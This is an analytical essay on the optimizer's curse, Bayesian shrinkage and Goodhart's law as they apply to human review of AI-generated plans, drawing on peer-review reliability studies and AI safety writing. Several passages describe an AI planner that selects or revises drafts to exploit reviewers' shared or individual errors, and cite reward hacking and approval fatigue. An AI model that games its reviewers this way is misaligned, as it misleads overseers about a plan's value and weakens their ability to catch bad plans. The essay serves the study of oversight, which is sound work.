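Two people can also make the same mistake. Suppose half the proposals include a detailed cost table, which impresses both analysts. On average, they score proposals with a table 24 too high and those without one 24 too low. Each analyst also makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 18. The total error variance is 24² + 18² = 900, so σ is still 30 and w is still 0.64.

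However, the analysts now agree more closely. Their scores share the true values and the effect of the cost table, so r = (1,600 + 576)/2,500 = 0.87. If the manager used r as her weight, she would shrink a score of 245 to 233 instead of about 211. With eight proposals, her estimate for the winner would be about 16 too high on average.

More analysts would not help if the cost table impressed them too. The average of a hundred analysts would have a reliability of almost 1, but only about 74% of its variance would come from true values. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives a simpler example. If two committees both chose papers by the number of references, the committees' decisions would be consistent but not correct.

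The manager can use outcomes to detect the shared error. If she plots the results of completed plans against their original scores, the slope of the best-fitting line estimates w, whether or not the reviewers shared errors. Luck in the outcomes adds scatter but doesn't change the slope on average. If luck has a standard deviation of 30, then 25 completed plans chosen at random would typically give an estimate of w that is off by about 0.15. She can also use adopted plans if she chose them by score alone, but their scores cover a narrower range, so the estimate is less precise.

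Reviewers can reduce the shared error by checking a plan's claims. In the model of You and colleagues, reviewers verify the evidence for some papers, which they then score correctly, and judge the rest by impression. If impressions have τ = σ = 1 and reviewers verify half the papers, w for the whole set rises from 0.5 to 0.67. (The paper's own formula gives 0.8, because it halves the error in every score instead of removing it from half of them.)

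### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gave about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
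| Papers accepted by only one committee | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, if committees had accepted at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The correlation is the reliability of a committee's average score, usually from at least three reviewers. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single reviewer's reliability would be only about 0.3.

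Cortes and Lawrence got a higher figure by analyzing about 6,000 review scores from 2014. They attributed a variance of 1.28 to quality that all of a paper's reviewers recognized, 0.24 to differences in reviewers' generosity, and 1.27 to individual opinion. After correcting for generosity, the reliability of one reviewer is 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50. Averages of three such reviewers' scores should correlate at 0.75, above the 0.55 observed between committees, though Cortes and Lawrence consider 0.50 and 0.55 consistent.

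Reviewers on the same committee may agree more than reviewers who never interact. In 2021 the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous. Discussion also did little to bring the committees closer. The correlation between them was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. A manager who wants to measure r should therefore collect scores before the reviewers talk.

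The committees agreed least about the top papers. In 2021 they recommended 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for the conference's most prominent slots, and only three papers were on both lists. If scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.59, about seven would be expected. These numbers are small, and the committees also considered how many people a paper would interest. Still, someone who picks a single winner is relying on scores in this range.

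Cortes and Lawrence also compared scores with citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. The narrow range of scores among accepted papers lowers the correlation but doesn't fully explain the result, because a correlation of 0.5 among all submissions would still be about 0.27 among the top 23%. Scores did predict citations among rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than good ones, though citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's value.

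### Reviewers of grant applications

Grant reviewers judge a plan before anyone carries it out, unlike conference reviewers, who see a paper's results. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7.

| Funder | Reliability of one review | Average number of reviews | Reliability of the average | Reviews needed for 0.75 |
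|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer Society | 0.29 | 4.7 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 0.26 | 4.5 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council | 0.23 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.18 | 4.6 | 0.50 | 14 |

If reviewers' errors are independent, a manager should move a single reviewer's score 70% to 80% of the way toward the average. Scores at the Foundation Dam have a standard deviation of 0.84. If one reviewer scored each of fifty applications there, the highest score would on average be about 1.9 points above the mean, and about 1.5 of those points would be luck. With the usual 4.6 reviews per application, the highest average score would be about 1.1 points above the mean, and about 0.6 of that would be luck. Any error that the reviewers share would add to the part due to luck.

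The Foundation Dam's reviewers had the lowest reliability, even though their scores differed by the fewest points. Scores there varied less than at the other funders, so even small disagreements were large compared with the differences between applications. This may also explain an apparently contrary finding by Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, that reviewers of the European Union's Marie Curie research grants agreed very closely. They suggest that the high quality of the proposals was part of the reason. If nearly all the proposals are good, reviewers can agree closely and still be unable to tell which is best. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analyzed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 grant proposals in Austria and found that a single rating had a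 reliability of 0.26.

Hesselberg and colleagues found few ways to reduce the disagreement. Correcting for each reviewer's general strictness would reduce it by only about 1.5%. Reviewers who did in-depth reviews disagreed 6% less, but outside experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed 15% more. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications.

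### Research ideas before and after execution

There is little evidence on how well people's scores predict the outcomes of AI-written plans. The most direct comparison began with *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), in which an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics in language processing. About 200 per topic remained after near-duplicates were removed. The model ranked these by comparing pairs, and human experts then scored the agent's top-ranked ideas alongside ideas written by researchers, without knowing who had written which.

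The experts agreed less than NeurIPS reviewers did in 2021. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked whether the halves agreed on which ideas were in the top and bottom quarters. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 66.0% for NeurIPS papers and 50% for guessing. If scores are normally distributed and the second half sorted ideas as above or below its median, 56.1% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1.

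Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of those topics, without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours on experiments, and each wrote a short paper, which other experts scored blind. The table gives average scores out of 10. "All" covers the 49 ideas of each kind in the first study, and "executed" covers the 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas that the researchers carried out.

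| Measure | AI ideas, all, before | AI ideas, executed, before | AI ideas, executed, after | Human ideas, all, before | Human ideas, executed, before | Human ideas, executed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.62 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.86 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.18 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.56 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 5.48 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 5.10 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 4.83 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.69 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

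After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell by 1.05 to 1.98 points across the four measures. The human ideas lost 0.63 points on the overall score and hardly changed on the other three. The AI ideas' drop was significantly larger on all four. The AI ideas had scored higher than the human ideas before execution and scored lower afterward, although the later difference wasn't statistically significant when each idea counted once.

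Selection could have contributed to the scores, because the model picked its best ideas from about 200 per topic. But the experts scored those ideas afterward, so luck in the model's ranking could have raised their scores only if the model and the experts favored the same features. The model's ranking matched the experts' scores only 53.3% of the time, so they probably shared little error of this kind.

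The executed AI ideas also happened to score higher than the full set of AI ideas, by 0.16 points on novelty and about 0.5 on the other measures. Some of that lead was probably luck and would disappear in a new evaluation. Even if all of it was luck, it would explain only 15% of the AI ideas' loss on novelty and about 28% on the other measures. The executed human ideas scored slightly lower than their full set on three measures, so luck could also have made their losses look smaller. Together, these selection effects could explain at most about 10% of the difference between AI and human losses on novelty and 48% on the overall score.

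Si and colleagues also reviewed 49 AI ideas that one researcher had picked from the same agent's output. These scored higher than the agent's own picks, so selection could explain even less if they were used as the comparison.

The rest of the loss looks like bias in the experts' scores for AI ideas. Before execution, some experts wrote that their scores assumed the method would work. Afterward, reviewers criticized missing comparisons with earlier methods, heavy computing requirements and small improvements. For six AI ideas, the researchers had to replace a proposed human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding those six didn't change the result. One AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist. The researchers also spent less time on AI ideas, 94 hours on average compared with 113, which might account for part of the difference.

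Within each group, scores before execution were poor predictors of scores afterward. The correlations ranged from −0.32 (excitement) to 0.17 (effectiveness) for the AI ideas and from −0.08 to 0.21 for the human ideas. With about twenty ideas per group, each correlation could easily be off by 0.2. Noise in the scores after execution also weakens the correlations, but nothing here suggests a large w.

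If w is close to zero, the manager should give almost every AI idea the same estimate, the average result for AI ideas. That average has to come from executed ideas, because the experts' scores would make it more than a point too high. The study covered only research on prompting methods for language models and used a model from 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated it with current models.

### Approving an AI agent's plan

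People increasingly review plans written by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Recent studies of these reviews don't compare people's scores with the plans' results, so there is no published estimate of σ, τ or r for them. The studies describe some of the errors reviewers make.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. A manager therefore can't estimate σ by asking reviewers how sure they are.

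A plan may also differ from what the agent does. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) interviewed software developers, some of whom drafted plans with an agent before it started work. The developers felt they had little control over how the agent worked, even when they had given it written instructions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents, notes that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level mistake in a later step. It recommends judging human oversight by how many errors people detect and how well they intervene, rather than by whether there is an approval step.

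Many agents ask only for approval, which gives the manager much less information than a score. Suppose a reviewer reads fifty plans, with τ = σ = 1, and approves those whose scores are in the top 40%. If she reports the scores, the manager can choose the highest-scored plan, which is worth 1.59 more than the average plan. If she reports only yes or no, the manager has to pick at random from about twenty approved plans, which are worth about 0.7 more than average. The manager also can't shrink an approval, because a plan that barely passed looks the same as one that passed easily.

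The NeurIPS data contain a version of this loss. In 2021, committee members noted whether each decision was firm or borderline. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that 23.0% of decisions were inconsistent, but the rate fell to 16.0% when they stopped counting a borderline acceptance and a rejection, or a borderline rejection and an ordinary acceptance, as a disagreement. Many of the disagreements were therefore between committees with nearly the same opinion.

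Approvals can also make reviewers look more reliable than they are. If two reviewers each approve 95% of plans at random, they will agree on about 90% of them, although r is zero. This could easily happen in practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper, describes "approval fatigue," in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention. It also discusses anchoring, the tendency to agree with an AI system's decision if you see it before forming your own opinion. If both reviewers see the agent's recommendation first, it may shift their scores in the same direction, which would raise r without raising w.

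### Reading more plans

The formulas for the overstatement assume that σ stays the same as K grows. With a human reviewer, σ might rise, because reading fifty plans leaves less time and attention for each. Suppose τ is 40, and the manager's reviewer can read ten proposals carefully, with σ = 30, or fifty in a hurry, with σ = 60. In both cases the winner is worth about 50 more than the average proposal. But the overstatement rises from 28 to 112, so the extra forty proposals would make the forecast much worse without improving the choice.

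How σ changes as a reviewer works through many plans is unknown. Hesselberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers who rated many applications were stricter and more reliable than those who rated few. But this compares different people, and funders may give more applications to better reviewers. Their own study used age as a rough substitute for experience and found no clear effect. In the 2014 NeurIPS data, reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter, less confident and more generous, which suggests that hurried reviewers score differently. None of these studies followed one reviewer through a long list of plans.

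The manager could test this by putting copies of a few plans near the beginning and end of a long list, in random order and with changed titles. If a plan's two scores differ more in a list of fifty than in a list of ten, the reviewer's errors are growing. If the later scores are consistently higher or lower, the reviewer's standard is drifting, and a plan's chance of winning depends partly on its place in the list.

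## Whether shrinkage works for human review of AI plans

People who review a plan from an AI system often see one draft out of many. The system may have written a hundred drafts, ranked them and submitted the one at the top. Call this system the planner. A reviewer scores the submitted draft and shrinks the score, hoping that the result will equal the draft's true value on average. The argument that it will has four premises:

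1. The plans come from a population whose average value and spread she knows.
2. Her error doesn't depend on how the planner found the plan.
3. She knows the size of her error for plans as unusual as the winner.
4. The tail of her error distribution isn't too heavy.

If all four hold, she doesn't need to know how many drafts the planner wrote.

### Where the plans come from

The manager has years of records on her staff's proposals, which average 150 with a spread of 40. Drafts from an AI model are a different population, and a new model or a reworded request may change it again. Suppose a planner's drafts average 120 with a spread of 10, while the reviewer's σ is still 30. If the planner submits the highest-scored of 50 drafts, its score averages 191 and its true value averages 127. Shrinking a score of 191 using the staff's average and spread gives 176, which removes less than a quarter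 of the overstatement of 64.

She could measure the new population. If she carried out ten randomly picked drafts, and luck in the outcomes had a standard deviation of 30, she would know the drafts' average to within about 10. She could estimate the spread by having two reviewers score the same drafts, provided their errors are independent. Both figures would apply only to that model and that kind of request. A company that asks one model for similar plans every week could satisfy the first premise. For a single request to a new model, the prior is mostly a guess.

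### Selecting on the score or on the error

Suppose the reviewer does know the population. The drafts' true values average 0, τ = σ = 1, and the planner has written 100 drafts. Shrinkage halves every score. Whether the halved score is right depends on how the planner picks the draft.

In one case, the planner can predict the score the reviewer would give each draft, including her errors, and submits the draft with the highest predicted score. This is the ordinary optimizer's curse with 100 plans. The submitted draft's score averages 3.55, and its true value averages 1.77. The reviewer's shrunk estimate also averages 1.77, so she is right on average even though she doesn't know about the other 99 drafts.

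In the other case, the planner submits the draft that the reviewer will overrate the most.

1. The largest of 100 errors averages 2.51.
2. The planner ignored true value, so the submitted draft's true value averages 0, like that of a randomly picked draft. Its score therefore averages 2.51.
3. The reviewer shrinks this to 1.25, which is 1.25 too high.

The planner can also use a mixture of the two. Suppose it ranks drafts by a × true value + b × error. Then the amount by which the shrunken score is too high is

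remaining overstatement = κ_K(b − a) / (2√(a² + b²)).

This is zero only if a = b, when the planner ranks drafts by the reviewer's score. The table gives averages for 100 drafts.

| What the planner selects on | Reviewer's score | Shrunken score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.51 |
| Planner's own score, with independent error of the same size | 1.77 | 0.89 | 1.77 |
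| Reviewer's score, predicted exactly | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Reviewer's score, predicted with as much noise as signal | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| True value plus twice the error | 3.36 | 1.68 | 1.12 |
| Error | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Error minus true value | 0 | 0 | −1.77 |

In this model, the three rows with an average score of 2.51 have the same distribution of scores, but their submitted drafts are worth 2.51, 1.25 and 0 on average. The reviewer therefore can't determine from her scores which of these averages applies. She could do so with a fresh evaluation, if its errors are independent of hers and the planner had no way to predict them.

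Shrinkage is too pessimistic when the planner has good judgment of its own. If the planner selects the draft using its own independent score, the submitted draft is worth twice the reviewer's shrunken estimate, because the planner's choice is evidence about the draft's value that the reviewer's score doesn't include.

### Which searches resemble which case

A planner comes close to selecting on the reviewer's score when it writes many unrelated drafts and submits the one ranked highest by a model trained to imitate her. The model can reproduce only the repeatable part of her error, such as overrating plans with detailed cost tables, and not the mistakes she makes because she is tired one afternoon. If half of her error variance is repeatable and the model predicts that half perfectly, the submitted draft scores 3.07 on average. She shrinks this to 1.54, but the draft is worth 2.05 on average,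 so shrinkage is again somewhat too pessimistic.

A planner can select for the reviewer's errors without intending to deceive. If it submits the highest-scored of 100 rewordings of one plan, the choice depends entirely on those errors, just as if the planner had deliberately looked for the largest error. The same is approximately true of any search whose drafts differ much more in how they look to the reviewer than in how good they are.

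When a planner revises a plan in response to a scorer's complaints, it can create errors as well as select among them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that revised an agent's instructions to agree better with a model judge. One test case had a reversed label, so the judge counted it as a mistake when the agent correctly flagged missing tax clauses. To fix this supposed mistake, the program deleted the tax-compliance rules from the instructions, which raised the agent's measured performance but lowered its actual performance. The wrong label had little effect on the average score, but it determined what the program changed. This is a single case caused by a plain bug, so it doesn't show how often such revision goes wrong.

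A planner can also exploit an error that all the reviewers on a panel share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that disagreement among evaluators gives no information about such an error. If half of each reviewer's error variance is common to a large panel and the planner submits the draft with the largest shared error, the panel's score averages 1.77 while the true value averages 0.

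The same paper covers planners that see earlier scores before they write the next draft. Its guarantee then requires the assumptions about errors to hold at every step, given everything that has happened so far. A reviewer who measured her σ on plans written before the planner saw any of her scores has not checked whether they do.

### Features the reviewer can't see

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a more general reason to expect errors that depend on the search. Neth starts from a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which a state of the world has several features, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a measure counts only some of them. In any state that maximizes the measure, every uncounted feature is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, someone could lower an uncounted feature and use the freed resources to increase a counted one,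 which would raise the measure.

In Neth's example, a state with features x and y is worth x + y, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. To adapt this to plan review, suppose ordinary plans average x = 3 and y = 3. The reviewer can judge x but not y, so she assumes y is 3 and scores every plan at x + 3. Her errors average zero for ordinary plans. A planner that maximizes the score she gives will reduce y to 0 and raise x to 4.25. That plan scores 7.25 but is worth only 4.25, while an ordinary plan is worth 6 on average.

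Shrinkage can't correct this. A shrunken score always lies between the original score and the prior mean, here between 7.25 and 6, so a plan that scores above average never drops below average after shrinkage, even if it is worse than average. To correct the error, the reviewer would have to learn that y has fallen, but she can't judge y.

Neth also examines when maximizing the measure does harm. Moving from x = 2 and y = 2, worth 4, to a state worth 4.25 is an improvement. But maximizing is certain to make things worse if some uncounted feature matters so much that every state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Neth thinks this is often plausible.

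The theorem concerns a search that runs until it reaches the maximum. Neth says that the model leaves out uncertainty and strategic behavior, and that it doesn't specify how quickly the harm sets in. A planner that picks the best of twenty conventional drafts may never get near that extreme, while one that revises a single plan for thousands of rounds could get much closer.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of intelligent agents, similarly questions whether a prior can anticipate the problems with proposals that a search has optimized to score well under that prior. It says a human's judgment certainly couldn't.

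The reviewer can partly correct for this selection. If she knew that the planner submits the plan with the largest of 100 errors, she could subtract the average size of that error, 2.51, from the score before shrinking it. Her forecast would then be better than for a randomly picked plan, because the largest of 100 errors has a standard deviation of only 0.43, compared with 1 for a single error. The standard deviation of her estimate would fall from 0.71 to 0.39.

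*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) proves a general version of this for a researcher who chooses which data an evaluator sees. If the evaluator anticipates the selection, it makes the evidence more informative when the noise is normal, but less informative under some other distributions. But the reviewer now needs to know K as well as the planner's rule. If she thought the planner had 10 drafts when it had 100, her estimate would still be about 0.72 too high.

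People may not make such corrections well. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment based on the same theory, in which one participant could manipulate the choice of data to win another's approval. The participants who selected data behaved as the theory predicted and always gained from being able to manipulate the sample, but those who evaluated the data departed significantly from the theory.

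As long as the planner, its instructions and the amount of search stay the same, the reviewer can skip the theory and fit a line to the scores and outcomes of past submitted plans. In the case with the largest error, the line would show that plans scoring 2.51 have an average value of 0.

### Error on unusual plans

A reviewer can measure σ on ordinary plans, but the winner of a wide search is rarely an ordinary plan, so that σ may not apply to it. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) used simulated robots to compare how well a scoring model worked on labeled data and on a planner's proposals. The model was trained on people's preferences, and the planner used it to score 256 proposals at a time in its search for the best next actions. For a task with a drawer, the model had an accuracy of 0.88 on held-out data, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the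 true reward. For a hopping robot, the correlation was higher on the proposals (0.66) than on the labeled data (0.08).

If values and errors were normally distributed, the correct weights on the proposals would be the squares of those correlations, about 0.005 for the drawer and 0.44 for the hopper. The usual accuracy checks would have led a reviewer to trust the scorer too much in one case and too little in the other. These numbers come from robot movements and a learned scorer, so they don't carry over to people reading written plans. But the results show that a scorer's reliability can differ greatly between the plans used to test it and the plans a search proposes.

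The paper also found two ways that harder search made results worse. In one, the scorer's estimate of what the robot actually did rose while the true reward fell, so the planner had found situations that the scorer persistently overrated. In the other, the estimate fell too, because plans that looked good in advance turned out worse once the robot began to carry them out and replan. Rescoring the plan with the same scorer would expose only the second problem.

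Bastani and colleagues explain why ordinary tests miss this. These tests measure a prediction model's average accuracy, but optimization favors the rare cases that the model overestimates most. A model can therefore be accurate on nearly all cases and still badly overestimate the few the optimizer picks.

Yudkowsky makes the strongest version of this argument in his account of Goodhart's curse, the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. He argues that the Bayesian remedy assumes the prior and the estimates of σ contain no large mistakes. If there are such mistakes, a search over enough options will tend to select the options they affect.

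A small flaw is enough to produce the effect. Suppose τ = 1 and the reviewer believes σ = 1 for every draft. She is right about 99% of drafts, but the other 1% are of an unfamiliar kind with σ = 10. She halves each score and chooses the draft with the highest result.

| Number of drafts | Shrunken score of the winner | True value of the winner | True value without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
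| 100 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

The flaw hardly matters with ten drafts. With a thousand, an unfamiliar draft wins about 96% of the time, the forecast is very wrong, and the winner is barely better than a random draft. If the reviewer knew that σ was 10 for the unfamiliar drafts, she would give their scores a weight of about 0.01, and they would almost never win. The table supports Yudkowsky's claim about wide searches, but it also shows that shrinkage with a slightly wrong prior works well enough for a manager who compares ten plans.

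He also concedes that no one has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse, and that choosing the option with the highest score works well if values and scores are jointly normal.

A reviewer can reduce the risk by limiting where the planner searches. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) studied planners that predict the results of a robot's actions as images and choose the plan with the best predicted score. Where the prediction errors were large, the plan that scored best among many was usually the most overrated one, and more search mainly improved the predicted score rather than the actual result. Searches that started from human demonstrations stayed in regions with smaller errors. The manager could similarly ask for variations on projects her company has completed. She would give up some better ideas, but her σ would be more likely to apply.

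### Tails

With heavy-tailed errors, a constant weight shrinks extreme scores far too little. A reviewer who knows the shape of the tail can correct for this by using Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior mean. For example, with the heavy-tailed errors from the earlier table (σ = 1) and normal true values (τ = 1), the posterior mean is about 1.5 for a score of 3, 1.3 for a score of 4 and 0.5 for a score of 8. A constant weight of 0.5 would give 1.5, 2 and 4. A reviewer using the posterior mean would therefore prefer a plan that scored 3 to one that scored 8.

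But she probably doesn't know the shape of the tail. If one plan in a thousand gets an extreme error, a record of 200 completed plans will most likely contain none. And knowing the shape is not enough if the errors depend on the plans' values, as they do in the model in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

*Embedded Agency* discusses a rule called quantilization that doesn't require knowing the tail. The chooser ranks a large number of plans from a source she trusts, keeps the top fraction f and picks one of those at random. If the scores of all plans from that source are too high by c on average, counting underestimates as zero, the picked plan's score is too high by at most c/f on average. The worst case is when all the overestimation is in the top fraction.

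For the manager's staff, σ = 30 and normal errors make c about 12, so picking at random from the top tenth limits the overstatement to 120. The limit holds for any error distribution with the same c. With normal errors, the actual overstatement would be about 32. The limit is too loose to help with a budget, but it rules out the kind of disaster that choosing the very highest score can cause. It also depends on the submissions being random draws from a distribution that the manager has checked, which they no longer are if the planner has already searched for high-scoring drafts.

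### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can break its connection to the goal. The table applies them to the reviewer's scores.

| Type | What happens | Effect of shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is true value plus noise, and selection favors both | Corrects the forecast if the prior and σ are right |
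| Extremal | Very high scores occur where the usual relation between score and value no longer holds | Helps only if the prior already allows for the change |
| Causal | Someone raises the score by changing something that doesn't raise the value | Removes part of the false gain at best |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the chooser's use of the score | No general protection |

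Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided." This is compatible with the no-disappointment proof, because shrinkage predicts the gap between score and true value but doesn't make the score more accurate.

Garrabrant's earlier post, *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, since replaced by a newer version, gives an example of the extremal type. A score is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, each equally likely. The true value equals the score, except that it is 0 when the score is 1,000. The score and true value are almost perfectly correlated, and a line fitted to all the points would shrink a score of 1,000 only to about 996. The chance of drawing the bad point and choosing it is 1% with ten random draws and 63% with a thousand.

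The detailed cost table from the manager's company can illustrate the causal type. The analysts score proposals that include a cost table 24 too high and proposals that don't 24 too low. If a planner learns to put a cost table in every draft, every score is 24 too high. An average draft worth 150 gets 174, and the manager shrinks this to 165. She could subtract the 24 if the outcomes of earlier plans had revealed the habit.

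In the adversarial type, the planner or whoever runs it has a different goal from the reviewer. Garrabrant's example is a programmer whose employer rewards lines of code, so he writes a script that generates useless lines and takes the rest of the day off. In the last row of the table for 100 drafts, a planner that looked for bad plans the reviewer would overrate could submit plans worth −1.77 on average with ordinary scores, so the scores might reveal little of the problem.

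According to *Embedded Agency*, regressional Goodhart tends to appear first as optimization increases, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial Goodhart. A reviewer who finds that shrinkage works well on sets of ten drafts may therefore learn little about how well it works on sets of ten thousand.

### Whether uncertainty solves the problem

*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional type the easiest to beat and adds, "just use Bayes!" It gives an example in which Bayes' rule also improves the choice. True values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and every score is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A plan that scores 11 is almost certainly worth 1, and a plan that scores −8 is almost certainly worth 2, so someone who knows the two possible errors will choose the plan that scored −8.

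Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, later withdrew the claim that Bayes' rule fully beats even regressional Goodhart. According to the current text, the exact Bayesian calculation is often too hard to carry out, and its result is trustworthy only if the prior is realizable, meaning that at least one of the possibilities it includes is true.

Suppose the manager's prior says that σ is exactly 30, when it is really 60. With τ = 40, she uses a weight of 0.64, but the right weight is 0.31. Even if she completes a hundred plans and nearly all of them disappoint her, Bayes' rule still gives 0.64, because her prior gives no probability to any other σ. Demski points out that a Bayesian can see her estimates run too high without ever correcting them. He therefore asks for calibration as well, so that the estimates match the observed averages in the long run whether or not the prior contains the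 truth. The manager would fit a line to her completed plans and replace 0.64 with its slope.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, is more optimistic. He imagines a robot that loses points for running over a baby. On the way to its goal, it avoids the baby but crushes some vases, which its designers also valued but forgot to mention. He proposes that the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people value. If it estimates that one unknown object in six is valuable, it will choose a route that avoids most unknown objects.

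Armstrong expects people to underestimate their own uncertainty, and he thinks a system can learn this. In his example, people first say that one object in twelve is valuable, then one in nine, then one in six, when the true share is one in three. Because every correction went up, the robot moves straight to one in three. Similarly, a reviewer who has had to raise her σ after each year's outcomes should probably set it higher than the latest figure. Armstrong concludes that properly accounting for all our uncertainty removes the Goodhart problem entirely, though he admits there may be kinds of uncertainty nobody has thought of.

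Demski doubts that a mixture of somewhat wrong goals is safer to optimize than one somewhat wrong goal. Suppose the committee is unsure which of three standards is right and gives each a probability of a third. Plan A scores 6 by all three, and Plan B scores 10, 10 and 0. The committee chooses Plan B because its average is higher, 6.7 compared with 6. If the third standard is right, that plan is worthless. With only two plans this may be bad luck, but a search through thousands will tend to find plans that score high on most standards by scoring low on one. On Demski's first analysis, the right standard is sure to have some influence on the choice only if its probability is above a half.

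He concedes that the real situation should be better than this worst case, because standards that all fit the same evidence will mostly agree. But they can differ more on unfamiliar plans than on familiar ones.

In a later post, Armstrong listed conditions under which a mixture is safe enough. The mixture has to include the right standard without penalizing it for being complicated, and the standards have to be on comparable scales. If the true goal has diminishing returns, the mixture has to reflect that. In the committee's example, taking the square root of each score before averaging gives Plan A 2.4 and Plan B 2.1, so the committee chooses Plan A. Armstrong thinks the hardest condition to ensure is that the right standard isn't penalized for being complicated.

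Yudkowsky's objection applies to the estimates of uncertainty themselves. A cautious chooser avoids plans she considers uncertain, so a wide search tends to end at plans she is sure about but wrong about, like the unfamiliar drafts that the reviewer believed had a σ of 1. More evidence can make this worse if it answers the wrong question. In his example, an AI system is told to satisfy whatever human brains want most. While it knows little about brains, it takes people's protests seriously. Once it has studied brains in full, it concludes that they want heroin and no longer has a reason to heed the protests.

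Demski thinks calibration deals with much of the regressional type, since a calibrated chooser who sees many estimates turn out too high will stop accepting them. Calibration helps little with the extremal type, because it corrects only errors that have come up often enough to notice. A reviewer who has seen the outcomes of a hundred plans has seen about one from the top 1% of scores, and a planner that submits the best of a thousand drafts will regularly send her plans that score higher than that one.
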